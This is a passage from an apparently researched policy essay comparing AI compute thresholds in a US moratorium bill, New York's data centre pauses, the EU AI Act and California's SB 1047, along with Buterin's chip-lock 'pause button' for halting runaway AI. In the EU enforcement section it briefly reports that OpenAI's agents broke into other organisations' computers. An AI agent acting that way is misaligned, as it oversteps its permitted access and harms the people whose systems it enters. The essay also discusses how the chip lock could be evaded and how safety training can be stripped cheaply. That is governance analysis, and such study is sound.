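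Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in June, with the same definition and conditions. LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed no action in either chamber after the bill's referral to committees. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had called the legislation unlikely to advance when Sanders introduced it. After the November midterms, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But this Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

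### Twenty megawatts in chips

How much AI a 20-megawatt site can build depends on how much power each chip needs. Suppose an H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. The site can then run

20,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 14,000 chips.

At 40% utilisation, over 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), those chips perform

14,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

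That is five times the European Union's threshold. The table shows how long the same site would need for some of the training runs described earlier.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Time on a 20-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 day |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 week |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 20 days |
| Any run at the former US reporting threshold | 10^26 | 7 months |
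| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Almost 3 years |

The 1.4-kilowatt figure is an assumption, but it seems about right or too high compared with real data centres. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 675 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 has about 1,160. At those rates, 20 megawatts would run between 13,500 and 23,000 H100-equivalents. As chips get more efficient, the same power will provide more computing, so the bill's limit will become looser unless Congress lowers it.

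A company with a data centre just under 20 megawatts could therefore train models not far behind the best. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which the site could perform in seven months. The bill's findings quote a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. DeepSeek V4-Pro is much more capable than GPT-4, and the site could pre-train it in 20 days.

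Whether this is a fault depends on what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want the power limit to do. Colossus 2 has nearly 80 times the computing power of the 14,000-chip site, so a 20-megawatt limit would leave newcomers far behind the leaders and stop the leaders from growing. That is a sensible way to slow the race among the largest companies. But the bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Someone who accepts that estimate would want to know why the bill would let a company build a new 19-megawatt site.

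### What "at scale" might include

The sponsors could answer that the other half of the definition covers that site, because a company training large models there would be developing AI "at scale". But the phrase has no lower limit, so it might also cover clusters that the sponsors did not want to restrict.

The university laboratory with 16 H100s draws about 1/870 of the bill's power limit. If all the chips sit in one rack, that rack can receive more than 20 kilowatts, but the laboratory still falls below the limit. Whether the bill covers it then depends on the meaning of "at scale". An official might measure scale by the number of chips, the size of the models or the number of users. A laboratory that trains models with a few billion parameters, or runs one for 30,000 students, might or might not count. If it did, the university could not add another server to the cluster.

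A court would probably look for some difference between the two halves of the definition. If "at scale" meant only more than 20 megawatts, it would add only large sites with old-fashioned racks and air cooling, and Congress could have covered those by dropping the equipment test. That suggests the phrase also covers some smaller sites. But a judge might think it odd for a bill with a 20-megawatt limit to restrict a machine that draws no more power than a few ovens. A gaming PC would almost certainly be exempt on any reading.

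The bill currently has no exemption for research, but its sponsors could easily spare small projects. They could replace "at scale" with a number of chips or an amount of FLOP per second, or exempt universities by name, as New York has done. Uncertainty harms a small laboratory more than a large company, which can afford lawyers and wait for a ruling.

The halt would affect the concentration of AI in two opposite ways. It would stop Amazon, Google and other large companies from building, which a reporting threshold would not. But they would keep the data centres they already have, and no rival could build one of comparable size. If demand kept rising while the supply of chips in America stayed the same, the price of renting computing power would probably go up, and a small company that rents would suffer more than one that owns its chips. People who dislike the power of the largest companies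 may find that a halt protects those companies from new competition.

### Limits drawn for the electricity grid

Most of the pressure for moratoria has come from people worried about their electricity and water. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, counted more than 100 communities with moratoria by March. New York's first statewide proposal, Senate Bill S.9144, was introduced in February and would have stopped state and local permits for data centres able to use 20 megawatts or more. DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026) notes that unfinished sites could not have obtained any further permits they needed. Nixon Peabody's *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026) gives the moratorium's minimum length as three years and ninety days, and lists the bill's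 concerns as electricity demand, energy prices, grid reliability and the environment, with no mention of danger from the AI itself.

In June, New York's legislature passed a different bill, A11560, with a one-year pause. Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, said that 28 large data centres waiting to connect would add 9,682 megawatts to the state's grid, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own pause for sites of 50 megawatts or more. She said that data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources", as Hughes reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026). The legislature's bill still had not reached her in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t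 Go Far* (2026).

The table compares these measures with the cluster threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and converts megawatts to H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

| Measure | Facility threshold | H100s at the threshold | What it spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US moratorium bill | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or AI "at scale" | 14,000, or an unknown number | Finished sites, until their owners upgrade them |
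| New York S.9144 | 20 MW | 14,000 | Sites that already have all their permits |
| New York A11560 | 1 MW for a data centre, 20 MW for a "large" one | 700 and 14,000 | Research, education, medicine and manufacturing; projects already under construction |
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW | 36,000 | Research, education, medicine and manufacturing |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 FLOP per second | 100,000 | Clusters spread over several data centres |

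A cluster at Biden's threshold would draw about 140 megawatts, seven times the limit in Sanders's bill, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. The higher threshold made sense because Biden's order required only reports. Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the order counted only machines in a single data centre with very fast connections, so a developer might avoid it by spreading training across several data centres. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same numbers but dropped the single-data-centre condition.

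Twenty megawatts of video streaming strains the grid as much as 20 megawatts of AI training. The strain is also local, since a data centre in Texas does not affect electricity bills in Buffalo, whereas the risk from a dangerous model is much the same wherever its developer trains it. More efficient chips reduce the strain without reducing that risk, because they let a company do the same training with less electricity.

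The remedies differ as well. Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" and wanted developers to pay for the extra power and transmission lines they need. Hochul had already told regulators to write rules requiring data centres to supply their own power. Both are good answers to complaints about bills, but they do nothing about loss of control. If voters support a halt mainly because of their bills, much of that support will probably disappear once the companies cover these costs.

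New York's exemptions also make more sense as rules about electricity than as rules about AI risk. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists what the governor's order leaves out, including accredited universities, quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium. A university can tell at once that it is exempt, which it can't do under the federal bill. But the exemption depends on the building's purpose and has no upper limit. That would make it a weak rule about AI risk, since researchers can train a dangerous model as easily as a company can. A commercial developer doesn't need the exemption anyway, because it could build a 49-megawatt site with about 35,000 H100s and perform 10^26 FLOP in under three months. It couldn't get more capacity simply by building next door, because the order treats facilities on contiguous sites as one data centre, as the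 law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) explains.

### Buterin's case for defence first

Buterin had set out his own approach in January 2025 in *d/acc*, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). He wants people to develop technology quickly, but to favour inventions that protect over those that harm, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include better indoor air filtering, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, and software that developers have proved secure.

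Buterin agrees with Goertzel about the danger of a small elite, but he criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, a world of many independent projects faces a constant risk of catastrophe, and somebody may use that risk to become everyone's permanent protector. He also objects to central control, because everyone else has to live with the mistakes of the people at the centre. As an example, he cites the World Health Organization's long delay in accepting that Covid spreads through the air.

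The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for better air filters and safer software to protect anyone. So he asked himself what regulation he would support if they were right.

Buterin began with two warnings. The first was that regulators tend to write rules that fit the present too closely. He had defended SB 1047 against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, because its cost thresholds affected only the most powerful models. He came to doubt those thresholds after DeepSeek V3 was trained for $6 million and computing shifted from training models to answering queries. His second warning was that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from regulation, though he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe.

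Buterin's first choice is liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. He would put much of it on users, because they decide what an AI does. This would encourage developers to build tools that stay under a person's control. Where users are too poor to pay, the companies that build models or offer them as a service could share the liability. He also suggests making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to improve their security.

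Liability needs no threshold, so nobody has to decide which developers count as small. But it is weakest when a small developer causes great harm. A hobbyist whose AI agent causes $1 billion of damage can't pay for it, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody to sue. Making the owners of hacked equipment pay could also hurt small users, since a gaming PC is easier to break into than a bank's systems. Buterin recognises some of these problems and warns against spreading liability so widely that ordinary people are afraid to experiment.

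### A pause button for industrial chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. Governments could prepare by registering AI hardware and checking where it is. He prefers a lock inside the chips, which would work roughly like this:

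1. Manufacturers fit every industrial AI chip with a small, secure component.
2. Once a week, the component needs three digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. The signatures are the same for every chip in the world, so the three bodies can't keep one customer running and stop another.
4. If any of the three refuses to sign, all the industrial chips stop within the week.

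A law that orders data centres to shut down can exempt the army or a favoured company, and officials will feel pressure to add more exemptions. The shared signature in the third step makes such exemptions impossible, as long as every chip has the lock. Buterin contrasts this with Aschenbrenner's hope that America will gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He says that if anyone must be limited, it is better to limit everyone equally.

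Buterin exempts home computers because he wants to avoid a "dystopian" effort to put spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops, and because he believes the cut in computing can work without them. He thinks reducing computing by a factor of 10 to 100 could determine whether people stop a runaway AI. He also sees an advantage in the nuisance of a weekly connection, because it would make the public resist any attempt to extend the lock to their own machines.

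He made the same argument in his reply to Sanders in December 2025. As Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he argued that building a pause button mattered more than slowing down now, and that the debate should separate huge data centres from smaller or decentralised systems. According to the article's introduction, he warned that limits on large sites could hurt small ones, but according to the body, he said such limits could make AI safer without holding small projects back. The second version fits his essay much better. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also reports that he stressed the pause button and the decentralisation of computing.

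Buterin admits that both liability and the lock are temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Five years seems too long an estimate for running models, which home users can download within a year or two, and too short for training them. At the fourfold annual gain that Patel and colleagues cite, better methods would cut the computation needed for training about a thousandfold in five years. A gaming PC would then need 23 to 78 years to match a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP now, or somewhat less with better hardware.

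Better methods could also shorten the pause. At the same rate, developers would need only a sixteenth of the computing after two years, which would more than make up for a 90% cut. At the slower rate, with efficiency doubling every nine months, they would need about a sixth, and the cut would still hold. A 99% cut would last more than two years at either rate. Research would probably slow too, since people need large clusters to test ideas, but a government that wants two full years should plan for something closer to 99%.

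### Locks, vetoes and gaming cards

A pause button would be hard to install. Chips already in use don't have the lock, so the plan would take effect only as owners replaced them. Sanders's bill would delay that replacement, because it forbids upgrades. Every country that makes advanced chips would also have to take part, and China would have to trust international bodies with the power to stop its data centres.

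Some owners would try to remove the lock. A government that keeps chips in its own secure buildings has time to take them apart, and one that controls a factory can order a batch without locks for its army. Buterin relies on random inspections to catch this, but armies, the users he fears most, are also the least likely to let inspectors in. If one army kept its chips running while everyone else's stopped, the pause would give it the kind of lead that worries people who fear a coup.

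Requiring all three signatures would also let any one body stop the world's industrial AI chips, by mistake or as a threat. A shutdown would affect hospitals and emergency services that depend on those chips, so officials might hesitate to use it until the danger was obvious. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce the risk of an unnecessary shutdown, but two bodies could then keep the chips running when the third wanted to stop them. Buterin's version is the right one if a late shutdown is worse than an unnecessary one, as he believes it is with superintelligence.

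The exemption for home computers rests on a distinction between consumer and industrial chips, but the two are not very different. Three to ten gaming PCs match one H100. Their graphics cards would cost $7,500 to $25,000, not counting the computers to put them in, compared with about $31,000 for the H100 at MIRI's rough price. The cards are a poor substitute for training a large model because they have less memory and slower connections, but INTELLECT-2 showed that they can do some of the work.

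If the lock applied only to chips sold as industrial, a company could avoid it by filling a warehouse with gaming cards. It would need between 42,000 and 140,000 of them to match a 20-megawatt site. If the warehouse used air cooling and thinly filled racks, it would also escape the equipment test in Sanders's bill, however much power it drew. The bill would then cover it only through the words "at scale".

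Home users could also become more important during a pause. With industrial chips switched off, most of the remaining 1% to 10% of the world's computing power would be in consumer machines, and a volunteer network might be the largest AI project still running. Covenant's contributors would have to stop because they use data-centre chips, but owners of gaming PCs could continue. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak could perform nearly as much computation in 100 days as DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, although nobody has trained a model of that size over home connections.

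A limit on the number of chips in one place, whatever their type, would cover the warehouse. MIRI's draft treaty includes such a limit, though a very low one. A government could require locks or registration for anyone who keeps more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents together, and watch for bulk orders of gaming cards. A person with one card, or a university with 16 chips, would then be exempt without having to show what the machines were for. Volunteer networks would need a separate rule for whoever organises the training, since no single place holds many of their chips.

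## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act regulates models regardless of the hardware used to train them, so it doesn't need to define how many gaming cards count as a data centre. The Act took effect in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks competently, have applied since 2 August 2025. It places duties on a model's provider, the person or organisation that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. These duties grow with training compute, but the Act doesn't cap or forbid training at any size.

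### Duties at each level

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, which are hard to check. Under the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the European Commission, the Union's executive body, a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the rules, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is covered.

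At the prices used earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 on rented H100s. The 16-chip university cluster would take six months to perform it, and a gaming PC 24 to 80 years. The Commission's draft had set the line at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). A single H100 would have reached that in under ten months. The Commission raised the line after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academics and nonprofits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. The higher line still covers some very small models. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but training it took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

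The table gives the main duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out.

| Model | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| Under 10^23 FLOP | Normally nothing under these rules |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data; appoint a European representative if based elsewhere |
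| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, free and open-source | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Over 10^25 FLOP, open or closed | All the duties of a closed model, and also notify the Commission; test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from theft and tampering |

People who train a model and use it only at home have none of these duties, because they haven't put it on the market. Putting a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public website for download, but it gives no example of a hobbyist doing so. Hobbyists who publish a model therefore have to guess whether the upload was commercial.

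When many people build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. That would be Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI for Covenant-72B, rather than the owners of the machines. INTELLECT-1 is below the lower line, and Covenant-72B is well above it.

### Crossing 10^25, and arguing about it

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. A developer who expects to cross the line goes through these steps:

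1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total training compute.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the developer keeps count in case the total rises.
3. The developer may argue in the notification that the model won't be among the most advanced, using evidence such as test scores or forecasts of them.
4. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end, though the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

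The burden of proof is on the developer. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. But the comparison with the most advanced models gives a small developer a real chance. The Commission says it expects the standard for "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. The largest known training run is about 50 times the threshold, so a company that crosses 10^25 with a mediocre model in late 2026 has a good argument.

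Staying below 10^25 operations doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and the provider can ask for a review after six months. DeepSeek V4-Pro would be an obvious candidate, since it performs close to the frontier and its estimated pre-training compute is just under the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold itself without new legislation.

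### Where the open-source exemption ends

An open-source developer below 10^25 operations doesn't have to write documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. The Commission reasons that anyone can already examine an open model's weights, design and instructions. But the weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on, so the copyright policy and the data summary are still compulsory. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for Goertzel's projects, in which a developer who allows inspection has less to report.

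The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A developer loses the exemption by charging commercial users, requiring a special licence from companies with many users, or restricting the model to research, as a university might do out of caution. A developer also loses it by showing advertisements on the only website that hosts the model, but not by selling optional technical support. Licences may forbid some dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

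Developers get no exemptions for making a model open if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their duties increase sharply at that line, but the policy makes sense. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so the developer of a powerful open model should look for dangers before releasing it.

### A hobbyist fine-tunes a model

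Most home developers start from a model someone else trained. The Commission treats a person who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This test applies only to outsiders because, as Orrick explains, the original developer's later training counts as part of the same model.

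Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model, the size that Willison ran on a laptop, on 100 million tokens of text. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes

6 × 27 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP,

or one to five days on a gaming PC, if the job fits in its memory. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the original training took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and a third of it is 8.1 × 10^23. The hobbyist could repeat the project 50,000 times before reaching that.

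The original figure is often secret. If the hobbyist can't estimate it either, the guide becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The table compares the known and unknown cases, using Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Original model | Fine-tuning that makes a new provider | Cost on rented H100s | Time on a gaming PC |
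|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $1.1 million | 200 to 600 years |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $46,000 | 8 to 26 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $18 million | 3,000 to 10,000 years |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million | 800 to 2,600 years |

The hobbyist stays under the limit in every row. A small company might not, because the limit can fall for everyone who builds on a model if its developer doesn't disclose the training compute. In the first two rows, it falls by a factor of 24. A company that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the risk duties and must notify the Commission.

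The rule's weakness is that a little training can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% more computing, and another company that did the same would have stayed far below the rule's one-third threshold. Removing a model's safety training can take much less computing than that.

The Commission says that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should plan for smaller ones, including a hobbyist stripping out the safeguards. It is sensible to give the developer this responsibility, because it has the money to test for such changes and can decide not to release the weights. But developers have no duty to assess systemic risk for models trained with less than 10^25 operations, so nobody has to do this planning for most of the models that people can run at home.

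### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't punish anyone for breaking these rules in the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so a start-up with €1 million in sales faces the same maximum as a company with €500 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

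The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, a reporter asked on 11 September what the Commission could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first test of the rules. In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

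Those incidents happened inside laboratories, where the Act is hardest to apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. The exclusion protects a student's experiment, but a large company could try to rely on it for an unreleased model. The Commission limits this by counting internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights. Once a model is covered, its developer's duties extend back to the start of pre-training. Still, someone who fears a secret project inside a leading company has more reason to worry about this exclusion than about hobbyists.

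The Commission also has few people for the work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The case for a first filter

A small staff is one reason for a regulator to start with a compute threshold. In late 2024, the AI policy publication *Transformer* defended such thresholds after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, every start-up would have to run slow, expensive tests for dangerous abilities on every new model, even though most of those models couldn't possibly be dangerous and only the largest companies could afford the testing. *Transformer* would rather have regulators use training compute to decide which models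 need tests, then restrict only those that do badly.

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates would track danger better than compute does. But these are harder to carry out, and a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Nor can it count users before release. Developers know the training compute early because they have to plan and pay for it, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that others can verify it after training.

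Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations supports the claim that such a filter spares small developers. Only 12 developers made the 33 models listed, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. The smaller developers include the start-ups Mistral and Inflection, but no university or individual. Even the rules for the middle tier, which cover many more models, require paperwork rather than dangerous-capability tests.

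The threshold is less reliable at catching every capable model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. For such cases, *Transformer*'s essay suggested also covering any model that performs as well as those above the line, which it described as "a bit of a fudge". The Commission can do much the same by designating smaller models.

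The essay makes a strong case that thresholds can catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, probably in one of the largest models. It deliberately leaves open what should happen when better methods bring that ability to smaller ones. It also argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret training run and lie about it. A run at 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million, so more companies could afford to take that risk.

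### Which computing counts

For the 10^25 line, the European Commission wants developers to count nearly all computing that adds to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning. They must also count the computing used to generate private training data, even data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something don't count.

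Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the known relation between compute and performance was based on pre-training, that fine-tuning added little to the total, and that so many people fine-tune a model that recounting each time would be impractical. The Commission's one-third rule largely solves the recounting problem. The argument that later training adds too little compute to matter has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown.

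Distillation remains a large gap in the rule. A developer who trains a small model on a larger model's answers doesn't have to count the compute that trained the larger model, or the compute that generated the answers if somebody has already published them. Pistillo and Villalobos put the upper limit on the savings from such reuse at tenfold. At that limit, a model distilled with just under 10^25 FLOP could have abilities that would otherwise take about 10^26.

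Developers are also allowed a 30% margin of error in their estimates. A developer that honestly estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. If DeepSeek's later training brought V4-Pro to 1.02 × 10^25, the company could in good faith have reported a total above or below the line.

None of this counting covers what happens after release. Ansari points out that a modest model can become much more powerful when someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory and lets it work as an agent, and that developers can compress capable models to fit consumer hardware. He considers training thresholds useful for screening but not enough to govern how people use models. Leaving out what happens after release mostly suits home developers. A law that counted the computing used to run models would have to measure what people do on their own machines, or exclude home use and measure only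 what companies serve.

### A fixed line or a moving one

More models cross a fixed line each year. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models known to be above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many would cross the higher lines by the end of 2028. Their method had four steps:

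1. They projected that the computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They assumed that the largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023, and counted the models above each line.

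They also tried a line that moves with the frontier, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far.

| Line | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

There is no up-to-date count of models above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates its figure of over 30 to June 2025, so that figure is out of date when quoted for 2026. The detailed list of 33 still stops in mid-2025, although the database behind it has grown to more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI calls ten of the 33 estimates speculative, and it names another 22 models that it thinks are below the line but can't rule out.

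In 2024 developers announced about two such models a month. At that pace, there would be about 70 by the end of 2026 and nearly 120 by the end of 2028, close to the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Reaching their median would require a faster pace and would leave the Commission's 36 evaluators with more than four models each. The Act may cover a different number, since some developers will never offer their models in Europe and companies that heavily modify existing models could add to the total.

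For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's median projection was more than 200 models by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario gives 61 models and its aggressive one 528. Epoch extrapolated from past trends in investment and in the number of models, so the projection could be much too high or much too low.

A moving line, set at a tenth of the largest training run, keeps regulators' workload steadier because it rises with the whole industry. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all the training compute that Kumar and Manning counted. If that pattern continues, only a limited number of such models can be trained each year. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line would now be 5 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with compute figures on Epoch AI's list reach that level, and GPT-4 isn't one of them.

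If the line rose with the largest training run, the exempt models would keep getting better. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. After two years at that rate, the line would be 25 times higher. If better methods also doubled the value of each operation every nine months, a model just below the line would match one trained today with about 160 times the present limit. One company could also exempt all its rivals by training one enormous model. And regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might keep secret.

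People who mainly fear concentrated power have reason to like a moving line, since it keeps attention on the few leading developers. It is a poor choice for people who fear that a model with a certain level of ability could escape control or help someone build a weapon, because that model is no less dangerous after a rival trains a larger one.

The Act uses a fixed number to decide which developers must notify the Commission and a moving standard to decide which of them keep the heavier duties. This is a good compromise for a reporting rule, because a developer that has fallen behind can ask to be released from those duties and the Commission still learns that the model exists. But the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models depends on the same comparison. If home users can run today's most dangerous models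 in two years, those models will no longer be among the most advanced. Their developers could then argue that the models pose no systemic risk, even though far more people would have them.

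## California's frontier laws and the test of developer size

Europe's threshold depends on the model. California has also used financial tests, first the cost of training a model in SB 1047, and then the developer's revenue in SB 53. The legislature meant to exempt small developers both times, but the two tests exempt different groups of them.

### SB 1047: computing and cost together

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models". Training had to take more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the final text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and bills, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). For fine-tuning, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of more than $10 million.

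Wiener's critics had pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a threshold based on compute alone would in time cover ordinary models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the $100 million condition was added by an amendment meant to prevent this. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and meets both conditions. At less than about $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost under $100 million and the bill would no longer apply to it.

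The amendment made the protection for small developers hard to undo. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from adjusting them for inflation. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If better methods had made models trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, but those models would still have been exempt because they cost less than $100 million to train.

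Before training a model, developers above the line would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon it helped to make or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $49 million for a model like Grok 4.

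A home fine-tuner had none of these duties, but the original developer had to consider what home fine-tuners might do. Oddly, the text counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "derivative", for which the original developer is responsible, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes every hobbyist's version. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it would have mattered little because developers also had to guard against unsafe modifications and explain how they tested for them.

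### Complaints from people the bill exempted

Supporters of SB 1047 could not see why small developers were worried. Their guide, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said the bill would create little or no new work for the vast majority of AI start-ups. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill did not apply to anyone who neither spent such sums nor rented out very large clusters.

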